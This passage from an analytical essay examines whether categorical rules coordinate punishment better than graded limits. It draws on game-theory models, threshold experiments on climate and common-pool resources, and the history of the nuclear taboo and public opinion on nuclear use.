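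A coarse scale is between a death toll and a yes/no question. Hoffman and colleagues consider a scale with ten grades on which each observer's reading is equally likely to be right, one grade too high or one grade too low. A cutoff in the middle of this scale is stable if *p* is between one third and two thirds, so it would still unravel if *p* were 0.7. With a hundred grades and errors of up to ten grades, the range shrinks to between 0.476 and 0.524. Making a scale coarser helps only if observers also agree on the grades more often.

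### Do people punish by category?

Hoffman and colleagues use the model to explain a wide range of behaviour. The Boston Tea Party, for instance, followed a new tax on tea when the colonists' overall tax burden was falling. States have also risked war over islands of trivial value. On this view, others can help to enforce the norm "defend your territory" but not "defend it if it is valuable enough".

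A simpler explanation is that categories are easier to notice, remember and talk about. Hoffman and colleagues accept that this plays some part, but they doubt that it explains rules that governments keep when the stakes are high and they have time to think. They also argue that only their theory predicts that people will care more about categories when they punish in concert with others than when they decide only for themselves.

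Yoeli and colleagues tested this in two preregistered online experiments. In the first, 501 people read five short stories in which the amount of harm varied at random. In one story, state police execute between one and ten peaceful protest leaders, while in the control version nobody dies. The researchers asked whether allied countries should publicly denounce the government. The first execution raised support for a denunciation by 1.48 on the study's measure, and each further execution raised it by 0.01. In a story about an invaded island, the invasion raised support for defending the island by 1.06, and each extra thousand inhabitants raised it by 0.04.

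These striking results support the theory less than they appear to. Each person read only one version of each story, and someone who reads about six executions has nothing to compare them with. One execution may also be enough to bring most answers near the top of the scale. Either would produce the same pattern even if coordination played no part.

The second experiment comes closer to testing the theory's prediction. A player chose to roll either a fair die or an unfair one that favoured him, and his partner stood to lose 25 or 50 cents. Some of the 578 participants could pay to reduce the player's bonus. Others took the partner's place and could pay to leave the game before the roll. When the player chose the unfair die, the size of the possible loss affected what people paid to leave more than what they paid to punish, by about a third of a standard deviation. Both groups also responded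 to whether the die was unfair.

The theory predicts this, although each punisher acted alone, with no one to coordinate with. So the experiment can show at most a habit that people carry over from situations where punishment requires others to join in.

### When the payoffs depend on the harm

The unravelling argument assumes that the payoffs stay the same however great the harm. Economists had already studied global games, in which the payoffs vary with the situation and each player observes it with slight noise. Dalkiran and colleagues summarise the main results. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that a game that had two equilibria is left with only one as the noise shrinks. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied this to bank runs and currency crises, and found that a run or a collapse occurs at a single level of the underlying conditions.

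A small example shows how a cutoff can hold. Suppose two governments are each deciding whether to respond to a harm of severity *x*. A government that responds gets *x* if the other joins it and *x* − 1 if it is alone, and a government that stands aside gets 0. If both knew *x* exactly, they would gain from responding together whenever *x* was above 0, and each would respond even alone if *x* was above 1. Between 0 and 1 there are two equilibria, one in which both respond and one in which neither does.

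Each government now gets a private, slightly noisy reading of *x*. A government whose reading is at the cutoff again thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the other will respond, so it expects to gain *x* − 0.5 by responding. The cutoff settles at 0.5, where this expected gain is zero. If the governments started with a cutoff of 0.8, a government with a reading just below it would expect to gain about 0.3 by responding, so it would respond, and the cutoff would fall. If they started at 0.2, a government with a reading just above it would expect to lose about 0.3 by responding, so it would hold back, and the cutoff would rise.

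In this game, then, actors can coordinate on a graded measure without communicating, which is a second reason to reject the strong reading of premise 3. But when *x* is between 0 and 0.5, neither government responds, even though both would be better off responding together. The payoffs fix the cutoff at 0.5, so the governments couldn't move it to 0.2 even if a study found that was the best place to draw the line.

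They might be able to use a category at that point. If both know that the harm is 0.2, and their rule is to respond if the regime uses gas, each needs to be 80% sure that the other will respond. Inspectors like those in the first gas example would make each 90.5% sure.

How much real payoffs vary with severity depends on the case. A country that imposes sanctions loses about the same amount of trade however many people the other regime has killed, but its voters may give their government more credit for opposing a massacre than a single murder. If payoffs vary too little to bring *p* across one half anywhere on the scale, the cutoff unravels as before.

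This reasoning doesn't apply to actors who can enforce a limit without others joining them. Hoffman and colleagues note that the US Environmental Protection Agency can sue companies whose pollution exceeds a threshold, because it doesn't have to consider whether another agency will sue too.

### When everyone can see the number

The cutoff of 10,000 deaths unravelled because each government had only its own estimate. Suppose instead that a body they both trust publishes the toll, and it is 10,001. Each government knows that the other has seen the same figure, so if both intend to follow the rule, each can be sure what the other will do. Publishing the number turns "more than 10,000 deaths" into a yes/no event that is common knowledge.

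Hoffman and colleagues accept this. They suggest that Harvard students could have a norm of wearing flip-flops only when the large digital thermometer above Harvard Square shows at least 95 degrees. France and the United States could likewise enforce a limit on civilian deaths if they could commit to meeting at the United Nations and going through all their estimates together.

Dalkiran and colleagues give a similar example from academic life. A rising star publishes a paper that looks impressive but has no real insight. Most people in the field can see this, but each has only a rough idea of how many others can. Nobody wants to be the only one to snub him, so they keep inviting him. If everyone who saw the flaw knew exactly how many others had seen it, and the number was large enough, they could all stop.

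Suppose two governments both intend to follow the rule, and one has evidence that only just calls for action. For each of the cases above, the table shows the probability that this government should assign to the other acting, first when the evidence is private and then when it is public.

| Rule | Private evidence | A trusted body publishes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 deaths | 50% | 100% |
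| Use of gas, with a prior of 50% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Use of gas, with a prior of 1% | 19.5% | 100% |

The right-hand column is the same for all three rules. Governments can act together more easily on a published death toll than on a gas attack that each has to detect for itself. So public observability explains much of the coordination attributed to categories in the argument.

Some of the theory's own examples suggest the same thing. Dalkiran and colleagues treated Bouazizi's death in Tunisia as an event that created common knowledge. Hoffman and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that paper, later cited the death as a categorical event that could trigger a revolt where worsening poverty could not. The death was categorical and also created common knowledge, as did the new tax on tea, so we can't tell from either case which property mattered.

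Price-fixing is another example. Hoffman and colleagues argue that diamond producers can more easily keep to "only sell through De Beers" than to "charge at least 20% above cost". But producers don't know one another's costs. If an auditor published everyone's costs and prices, the 20% rule might hold too.

Publishing a figure is not always enough, because the actors also have to accept it. A government that would rather not impose sanctions has a reason to challenge the count, and the challenge is most plausible when the toll is close to the cutoff. Other governments then have to guess how many of their partners will use the dispute as an excuse, so they are relying on private judgement again. People can also dispute categories, for instance by arguing over whether tear gas counts as gas or who fired the shells. But many categories have the practical advantage of needing no trusted body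 to do the counting, as when the limit is a river that the armies on both banks can see.

A trusted count also does not solve Schelling's problem of where to stop. If one government proposes raising the limit from 10,000 deaths to 11,000, the other can point to the old limit and the habit of keeping it, but it will struggle to explain why 10,000 was the right number. A government that wants to permit "a little gas" has a harder case to make because it must say how much, and its partners can ask why it would stop there.

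## Experiments on known and uncertain danger thresholds

The governments in the last section had to choose their own cutoff, because the harm does not change in kind at 10,000 deaths. Other dangers have a natural threshold. A fish stock can collapse once it falls below a critical size, and a polar ice sheet may break down once the air holds too much carbon dioxide. Economists have used games played for small sums of money to study whether groups stay on the safe side of such a threshold, and how much it matters whether they know where it is.

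Many of these games follow a design that Manfred Milinski and co-authors published in 2008. Six players get €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and the group has to collect €120 by the end. If it falls short, the players risk losing the money they have kept. Some of Milinski's groups missed the target even though everyone knew what it was.

### Ten players and 150 chips

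Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, used larger groups and a single round. They put 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on chips and could buy up to ten cheap ones at €0.10 and up to ten expensive ones at €1. Each also held €20 that could only cover losses. Every chip bought earned each player in the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15. The instructions didn't mention the climate, but the cheap chips stood for ordinary emission cuts and the expensive ones for removing carbon dioxide from the air.

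Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but neither was binding.

Ten groups played each of four versions. In the first, the group needed 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the second, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200. The fourth combined both kinds of uncertainty. A computerised spinning wheel picked the unknown figures after the players had bought their chips.

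| Unknown to the players | Average proposal for the group | Average pledge per player | Average chips bought by the group | Groups that averted the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151.9 | 14.7 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149.1 | 14.4 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166.3 | 15.8 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167.0 | 15.5 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

In each of the two groups that failed with a known threshold, a single player bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. When the threshold was unknown, 16 of the 20 groups bought too few chips to have any chance of success. The other four had a 7% to 20% chance, and all four failed.

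When players knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, compared with 18% when the threshold was unknown and the loss was fixed. Many players in the latter group said afterwards that they had chosen their proposals to get others to contribute.

### Why the last chip matters

Without the €15 loss, this game would be a prisoners' dilemma. Each player would do best by contributing nothing, whatever the others did, but all would be better off if everyone contributed. A cheap chip costs €0.10 and earns its buyer only €0.05, but it earns the ten players €0.50 in total.

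A known threshold changes the incentives. If the other nine players buy 15 chips each, the group has 135 and needs 15 more to reach the threshold of 150. The last player would pay €6 for them and get €0.75 back. Buying none would save her €5.25 but cost her €15, so she buys them. If the others buy nothing, she can't reach the threshold alone, so she buys nothing either. As in the sanctions game, there is one equilibrium where everyone acts and one where nobody does, but here all the players prefer the first. Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't change this, because even a loss of €10 is more than she could save.

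If the threshold may be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so the group should buy 200. Each player still gains by leaving the expensive chips to the others, which makes the game a prisoners' dilemma again.

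In *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (2013), Barrett concludes that when countries know the threshold and would lose enough by crossing it, the prospect of catastrophe is enough to enforce a treaty.

Players who didn't know the threshold bought about eight chips each, although the theory predicts that they will buy none. Many bought all ten of their cheap chips. People often contribute more in such games than self-interest would suggest. The purchases didn't help most of these groups, because their totals were still below the lowest possible threshold.

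This breakdown has a different cause from the unravelling in the last section, which came from private estimates. Here the range was common knowledge. Common knowledge helps people coordinate, but it doesn't give them a reason to contribute when each would do better by holding back.

### How much uncertainty is too much

Let *w* be the width of the range in which the threshold may fall. If the others are doing their part, one more chip within the range is worth 15/*w* + 0.05 euros to its buyer. This covers the €1 price of an expensive chip only if

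*w* ≤ 15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by varying the range around an average of 150.

| Threshold | Value to its buyer of one more chip | Groups that averted the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
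| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None, though one had a 7% chance | 18% |

The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results so closely that they appear to come from the same groups, which would leave 30 new groups in the middle rows. Those groups behaved much as the theory predicts. Widening the range by five chips at each end was enough to stop every group from averting the loss.

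The dividing line depends on the prices and the size of the loss. If the players stood to lose €30 instead of €15, the line would be at about 31.6 chips. So the experiment can't show how precisely scientists would have to locate a real tipping point, but it suggests that groups can cope with more uncertainty when the disaster would be worse.

### Repeated games and Colombian fishers

The collapse is much less complete when players can watch one another over several rounds. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011) went back to groups of six playing ten rounds, and took 90% of the players' remaining money if their group missed the threshold. All ten groups that knew the threshold was €120 reached it. Another 40 groups knew only that the threshold was between €0 and €240, and five of them collected €120. Groups did worst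 when they also didn't know how likely each possible threshold was.

In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) repeated the known-threshold and unknown-threshold versions of the experiment in Australia. The average chance of averting the loss was 90% with a known threshold and 42% with an unknown one.

Even that gap overstates how badly the players cooperated. When the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240, a group would have maximised its expected payoff by contributing about $107, which gave it only a 44% chance of averting the loss. Contributing more would have cost more than the extra safety was worth. The groups contributed $101 on average, close to this optimum, whereas purely self-interested players would have contributed about $11 in total. In the 2012 game, by contrast, groups bought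 77 chips when 200 would have been best.

In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020) ran a fishing game with 256 fishers who depend on a shared resource, in four communities on Colombia's Caribbean coast. Groups of four shared a stock of 50 fish and could talk to one another. In some groups, whenever the stock fell below 28 fish, a climate event could slow its regrowth. Fishers who faced this danger caught less than those who did not, and cooperation did not break down when they were unsure whether the event would happen.

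Rocha and colleagues present this as evidence against the laboratory results, but the fishers knew that the threshold was at 28 and were unsure only whether it would come into force. Their game is therefore closer to the one with an uncertain loss, in which all ten of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups succeeded. Schill and Rocha (2023), in *Sustaining local commons in the face of uncertain ecological thresholds*, found that unequal catches and differences between communities seemed to weaken or even remove the effect on catches.

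### Warnings, talk and a good start

If uncertainty about the threshold is the problem, better science might solve it. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this by unexpectedly giving some groups a narrower range halfway through the game. A range of $84 to $156 made little difference. A range of $108 to $132 raised average contributions to $124 and the chance of averting the loss to 61%. With ten groups in each version, however, 61% was not significantly higher than 42%. Only two of the ten groups collected the $132 that would have made them safe. That would have cost each player $22, just $2 more than an equal share of $120.

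Knowing only a range for the threshold may not help groups cooperate. In *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024), 90 groups of four managed a shared resource. Groups that knew a range for the threshold cooperated about as well as groups that knew only that a threshold existed.

Communication helps more reliably. Ahsanuzzaman, Palm-Forster and Suter (2022), in *Experimental evidence of common pool resource use in the presence of uncertainty*, let groups of six students take tokens from a common pool, and nobody earned anything if the group took too many. The limit was either known to be 100 tokens or equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150. Without communication, groups exceeded the limit 23% of the time when they knew it and 62% of the time when they knew only the odds. Ninety seconds of text chat before each decision cut these figures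 to 5% and 45%. Some of the remaining failures under uncertainty were bad luck, since a group that took 100 tokens, the total with the highest expected payoff, would still exceed the limit one time in three.

Early contributions also matter when the threshold is uncertain. In one version of Dannenberg and colleagues' experiment, the least generous group contributed €6 in the first round and had contributed €26 by the end, while the most generous group contributed €14 in the first round and had contributed €118 by the end. Players seem to have taken the first round as a sign of whether they could trust the others. Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an experiment by Milinski and co-authors in which an intermediate target modestly raised the chance of reaching a known final target.

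### A threshold in nature and a threshold on paper

These experiments test premise 3 only indirectly. They vary how much people know about a real danger point, but none compares describing the same danger as a category with describing it on a scale. The known threshold was itself a number on a scale, 150 chips, and most groups had no trouble coordinating on it.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, come closest to such a comparison. They added a version of the chip game with no threshold, in which harm rose only gradually. Groups bought an average of 49 chips in this version, 77 with an uncertain threshold and 151 with a known one. The possibility of a sudden disaster seems to make people contribute more, but the versions with a threshold also put another €15 per player at stake, and that alone could explain the difference.

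A group that doesn't know where the danger begins can still agree on a line. Players in Dannenberg and colleagues' experiment did something like this. On average they proposed a total close to €120 in every version of the game, an obvious choice because it was the middle of the range and the total if everyone gave €2 a round. But of the 40 groups that faced an unknown threshold, only one collected the amount its members had first proposed. Agreeing on €120 did not create a jump in risk at that total, so a player who held back €2 made disaster only slightly more likely, just as a country that misses its share of the 2 °C goal adds only a little to the danger.

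Those proposals carried no penalty, but actors can attach one to a line they have drawn. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that this restriction turned a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game, because if enough others join, a country loses more by staying out than it gains from free riding.

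Groups don't always take that route when they can. In Barrett and Dannenberg (2017), *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, players could choose between a prisoners' dilemma and a game with a tipping point. Many groups kept choosing the dilemma, where the best outcome was better but harder to sustain, and they did worse than the groups that eventually switched. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, found that linking trade to contributions could help or hurt, depending on how much players had to gain from each. Countries that have to decide whether to restrict trade with an outsider also face the sanctions game again.

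## The nuclear taboo: its origin, meaning and strength

The restraint on nuclear weapons has lasted since August 1945, whereas the players in these experiments spent about an hour protecting a few euros. It held even when the United States was losing a war in Vietnam and the Soviet Union was losing one in Afghanistan. Few people expected this. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow said on the front page of the *New York Times* that nuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers cut their arsenals drastically. Schelling (2005) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, that nobody seemed to think Snow was exaggerating.

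Governments came to treat all nuclear weapons as a separate class, although they could have ranked weapons by how much they destroy, as some officials wanted. This is the best-known case of a category holding where a graded measure was available. It is much harder to establish that a taboo is why it held.

### A taboo, a tradition, a convention or plain fear

Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. The taboo is the belief that first use is wrong, and that belief may or may not explain why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. She calls it a taboo rather than an ordinary norm because people expect a breach to have awful and unpredictable consequences, and because leaders themselves see it as a taboo. They began using the word in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any record of non-use.

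The nuclear taboo is odd compared with a taboo such as the Hindu one on eating beef, because nuclear states own the weapons and train to fire them. The legal prohibition is also incomplete. In 1996 the World Court found nuclear use generally unlawful but could not decide whether it would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake. A newer treaty bans the weapons outright. It had the support of 122 states (Goddard and Larkin, 2025, *Nuclear Shibboleths*), but the nuclear powers reject it.

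The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers the term "tradition of non-use". As Goddard and Larkin describe this view, states treat nuclear weapons differently out of habit, and they know that breaking the habit would have serious effects. This restraint is more practical than a taboo, and a leader can weigh it against other considerations. There are at least three further explanations, and each implies that the restraint would fail in different circumstances.

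| Explanation | Why a leader holds back | Where the restraint might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The enemy or its ally would strike back | Against a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally |
| Convention kept from self-interest | One use would end a restraint that also protects the user | When the leader expects others to break it anyway |
| Tradition | Breaking a long record would damage the country's reputation | In an emergency bad enough to outweigh that damage |
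| Protection of civilians | The weapons kill too many bystanders | Against a remote military target |
| Taboo | Using the weapons is wrong and barely thinkable | Almost nowhere |

Scholars disagree about whether a taboo can have exceptions. Harald Müller holds that a taboo is absolute by definition. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery think it can be conditional, since most people regard killing as taboo and still accept it in self-defence. If the nuclear taboo also lapses when a state fears for its survival, it covers much less than the word suggests, because that is when a state would be most tempted to use nuclear weapons.

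### How governments came to treat the weapons as different

The first test of nuclear restraint came in 1950, when North Korea's army drove American and South Korean troops back to a small area around Pusan. People in the United States and Britain began to discuss using the bomb, but a successful landing at Inchon in September removed the immediate need. Schelling doesn't recall the American government worrying much then about spoiling a future tradition of non-use, so the earliest cases of non-use seem to have had causes other than concern for such a tradition.

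China then entered the war, and in December the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to plead with President Truman not to use the bomb. The United States again did not use nuclear weapons, either then or during the long fighting that accompanied the truce talks. Goddard and Larkin report that Tannenwald attributes this largely to norms. Many of President Eisenhower's advisers believed that atomic weapons could stop the Chinese, but the likely public reaction at home and abroad held him back. One official observed that atomic and conventional bombing might achieve the same military results but affect world opinion very differently.

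In February 1953 Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that the United States should break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. In October he said, "Somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". A few weeks later Eisenhower approved a policy document under which the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". In 1955 he told reporters that he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

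Schelling, who takes these quotations from McGeorge Bundy's history *Danger and Survival*, reads them more as exhortation than as policy. He doubts that anyone can abolish a taboo by announcing that it no longer exists. Dulles's complaints are also some of the best evidence that a restraint existed. Dulles had no reason to invent an inhibition that got in his way, and he evidently assumed that his colleagues felt it too.

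Dulles also looked for occasions to break the taboo. In 1954 officials discussed using three small atomic bombs to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina. Bundy suggests that Dulles and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also hoped a successful strike would help to make atomic bombs internationally acceptable. The following year, during a crisis over the island of Quemoy, the United States conspicuously shipped nuclear artillery to Taiwan. Schelling thinks Eisenhower might well have authorised its use against an invasion fleet at sea, with no civilians nearby, and that America's European allies might have approved. China did not invade. If it had, the United States might have used the weapons and ended the taboo, or Dulles might have had to leave them unused and so strengthened it.

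The policy changed under President Kennedy, whose defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pressed NATO to build expensive conventional forces so that it would depend less on nuclear ones. In September 1964 President Johnson said publicly, "There is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon". He added that no nation had used a nuclear weapon in 19 "peril-filled" years, and that using one now would be "a political decision of the highest order".

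Johnson's reference to 19 years impressed Schelling most. Johnson was treating the record of non-use as an investment that one bomb would wipe out. A president can accept that reasoning even if he agrees with Dulles that the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons is false, because the record is worth keeping whatever first produced it.

The United States then fought in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, although Lynn Eden, whose research Goddard and Larkin cite, finds that debates about using them continued throughout the planning for that war, as they had in Korea. Vietnam is weaker evidence for a taboo than it first appears. North Vietnam could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, but its allies China and the Soviet Union had them, and there may have been few targets that justified a nuclear bomb.

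The Soviet Union behaved similarly without admitting it. Throughout the 1960s Moscow insisted that any war in Europe would be nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft for dropping conventional bombs, which would have been useless in such a war. Schelling regards this as a form of arms control that neither side acknowledged. He never heard of any public discussion of whether the Soviet Union might use nuclear weapons during its long and humiliating war in Afghanistan.

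The 1991 Gulf War never properly tested the restraint on using nuclear weapons. Iraq had chemical weapons and had shown it was willing to use them. If it had used them to devastating effect on American troops, and the president had decided to go beyond conventional weapons, Schelling is confident that the military would have recommended battlefield nuclear weapons, because it had trained with them and despised poison. Crossing the line against gas could then have led to crossing the line against nuclear weapons.

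### Did the line have to fall there?

One explanation for this is that "no nuclear weapons" is a focal point, for the same reasons that "no gas" was. Schelling reports that people who opposed even the smallest nuclear weapons often argued that once armies used any, there would be no natural stopping place. Some compared using one to a recovering alcoholic's "one little drink".

Tannenwald accepts part of this but thinks it doesn't explain how the line arose. Focal points depend on culture and politics, and in 1945 there was no established line between nuclear and conventional weapons. An older military view held that weapons are morally neutral and that only how an army uses them matters. Eisenhower's remark about bullets reflects that view. The opposing view, that the weapon itself is forbidden, became accepted only after a struggle.

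On Tannenwald's account, much of the pressure for the taboo came from a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons. They were already stigmatising the bomb in the first fifteen years of the nuclear age, while the American government firmly resisted any ban on its use. The nuclear stalemate between the superpowers became a factor only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had appeared. American opposition to the taboo is evidence against the view that international norms simply serve the strongest states.

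The history therefore partly supports the idea that categories supply shared expectations. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons is easy to see, which probably helped it last. But an obvious category is not always enough, since the students overlooked the one city among famous presidents. People had to campaign for years before governments expected one another to treat the nuclear line as the important one.

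Eisenhower's alternative, "strictly military targets", was also a category rather than a point on a scale of destruction, although applying it requires someone to judge each target. No government proposed a limit such as "nothing above one kiloton" and saw it fail, so we can't tell from the record how a graded limit on nuclear weapons would have fared.

### Small weapons and the nuclear line

By the end of Eisenhower's presidency, engineers could make nuclear weapons with less explosive power than the largest conventional ones. Some military planners thought the taboo should apply only to bombs of the size used on Hiroshima. They had a good case if weapons are judged by yield, since a small nuclear depth charge far out at sea would do less harm than many conventional air raids.

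Schelling describes two replies. Some people took it as an axiom that nuclear weapons were different, and felt that anyone who had to ask why wouldn't understand the answer. Others worried about what using them would lead to. The neutron bomb, which kills with radiation while doing little damage to buildings, provoked this second argument in the early 1960s and again under President Carter. Opponents feared that because it seemed so usable, commanders would be tempted to fire it where other nuclear weapons were off limits, which would blur the boundary between nuclear and conventional weapons.

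The aversion extended even to peaceful nuclear explosions. Engineers proposed using them to dig harbours and canals, and in the 1970s some suggested setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns to make steam for electricity. Schelling saw arms controllers and energy analysts unanimously dismiss the cavern idea without argument. As far as he could tell, they thought that even "good" nuclear explosions were bad and should stay that way. If the scheme would have worked, people gave up a source of clean power to keep all nuclear explosions off limits.

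Newer weapons put more pressure on the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goddard and Larkin compare the 300-kiloton warhead on America's Minuteman III missile with the B61-12 bomb, which crews can set to 0.3, 1.5, 10 or 50 kilotons and which may land within five metres of its target. They cite an estimate by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that a Minuteman strike on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people, whereas precision weapons might kill as few as 700. Goddard and Larkin add that fallout and fire are unpredictable, and that any nuclear weapon used in a city would kill indiscriminately.

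If leaders hold back because nuclear weapons slaughter civilians, a bomb that kills 700 people removes much of their reason. A taboo on nuclear weapons should be unaffected, since the bomb is still nuclear. Some deterrence theorists think smaller weapons make nuclear war less destructive and therefore more likely, while others think these weapons make threats more believable and therefore prevent it. James Cartwright, a retired general who once commanded America's nuclear forces, said in a 2017 interview that he thought real precision could make the weapons more usable.

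The norm against assassination is a discouraging precedent for the nuclear taboo. Once drones could hit individuals accurately and with little risk to the attacker, governments began to defend "targeted killing" as lawful self-defence that spared bystanders. They kept the ban on assassination and argued that these killings fell outside it. A government that wanted to use a very small nuclear weapon could try the same approach, though it would be harder to deny that the weapon was nuclear.

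### What people say they would support

If the taboo is strong, ordinary people should oppose nuclear use even when it looks advantageous. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested this in *Atomic Aversion* by giving Americans a scenario about a strike on al-Qaeda. They found only a weak aversion, and support for nuclear use rose sharply when nuclear weapons were better than conventional ones at destroying the target. Those who objected did so mainly out of self-interest, because they feared setting a precedent that others might follow against the United States or its allies.

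In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) asked respondents to imagine a war with Iran in which a ground offensive would kill 20,000 American soldiers. Some read about a nuclear strike that would end the war by killing 100,000 Iranian civilians, and others about one that would kill two million. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, just over 59% would support a president who ordered the strike, whichever death toll they had read. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that public support for sparing civilians is "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

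Support for the strikes depended on how the question was worded. According to War on the Rocks, the study also asked people whether they themselves preferred an air strike to the ground offensive. They rejected the strike that would kill two million but accepted a nuclear or conventional attack that would kill 100,000. Yet at least 59% would back the president's decision in every case. Because that support was nearly the same for 100,000 deaths as for two million, the question about backing the president seems to measure loyalty to a president in wartime as much as any view about nuclear weapons.

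The answers to the preference question are harder to explain away, because people who accept 100,000 deaths from either a nuclear or a conventional bomb don't appear to treat nuclear use as a red line.

Later evidence is more mixed. Goddard and Larkin describe follow-up work in which Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found similar attitudes in France, Britain and Israel, although people everywhere preferred conventional weapons, all else being equal. Carpenter and Montgomery reran the Iran experiment with added questions about ethics and law, and found that norms against targeting civilians significantly constrained opinion. Carpenter writes in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Nuclear Taboo* that 83% of Americans believe nuclear use violates international law, a figure that has held steady since 2017. Support for nuclear use falls when people learn about the law or the weapons' effects.

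Plain questions also get very different answers than scenarios do. When YouGov asked Americans whether it was acceptable for a country to use nuclear weapons first, 16% said yes and 69% said no. *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo* (Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025), which reports a survey of Italians, suggests that plain questions capture rational opinions while scenarios provoke emotional attitudes. That may be part of the explanation, but scenarios also add details, such as thousands of soldiers to save and a promise that the strike will work.

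### Isolating the word "nuclear"

In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) tried to separate aversion to a category of weapon from aversion to the weapon's effects. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults to judge strikes on a munitions factory in China or Russia during a conflict between that country and Japan. The weapon could be cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological or nuclear. The chance of success was 95% or 65%, and the strike would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount" of people. The survey combined these features at random and showed each person ten pairs of strikes, asking them to choose one from each pair.

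The number of deaths affected people's choices most. But with deaths and effectiveness held constant, people liked nuclear weapons least, slightly less than chemical and biological ones. They chose a nuclear strike over a random alternative only 32.7% of the time. When the nuclear strike was likely to succeed and the non-nuclear strike was less likely to, 76% chose the non-nuclear one. People often preferred a more lethal strike with an acceptable weapon to a less lethal one with a disfavoured weapon.

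This is the clearest sign so far that the category itself influences at least the public. There are still two good reasons to hesitate before calling it proof of a taboo. First, China and Russia can retaliate with nuclear weapons, and earlier studies found less support for nuclear strikes on countries that can, so some respondents may simply have feared retaliation. Second, respondents saw no figures, so they may have taken "many" deaths from a nuclear bomb to mean more than "many" deaths from a conventional one.

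The people who would make or advise on the decision have been much harder to study. Herzog's *Atomic Responsiveness* (2025) reports an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British officials in policy jobs. When they read that the public strongly supported a strike, they became notably more willing to endorse nuclear first use against an enemy without nuclear weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) adds that public support also made them more likely to believe that a leader would order the strike. So leaders may not reliably prevent nuclear use if the public comes to favour it. But Reid Pauly's research on Cold War wargames, which Goddard and Larkin describe, found that senior players worried about retaliation and about looking like warmongers.

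### Russian threats since 2022

Since invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has tried to deter the United States and Europe from helping Ukraine by repeatedly hinting that it might use nuclear weapons. A taboo on using nuclear weapons doesn't forbid threats, but frequent threats could make their use seem more normal.

So far there is little sign of this among Russians. In a survey by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco, 64% disagreed with a nuclear explosion meant only as a demonstration, according to the Arms Control Association's *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*. 71% opposed a strike on a military target in Ukraine, even if the alternative had serious strategic consequences. Goddard and Larkin note that the demonstration would have taken place in an unpopulated area. Concern for civilians can't easily explain opposition to that, so the result supports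 the existence of a taboo, although some respondents may have feared NATO's response. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports that Russian support for nuclear use against NATO has not changed significantly since before the invasion.

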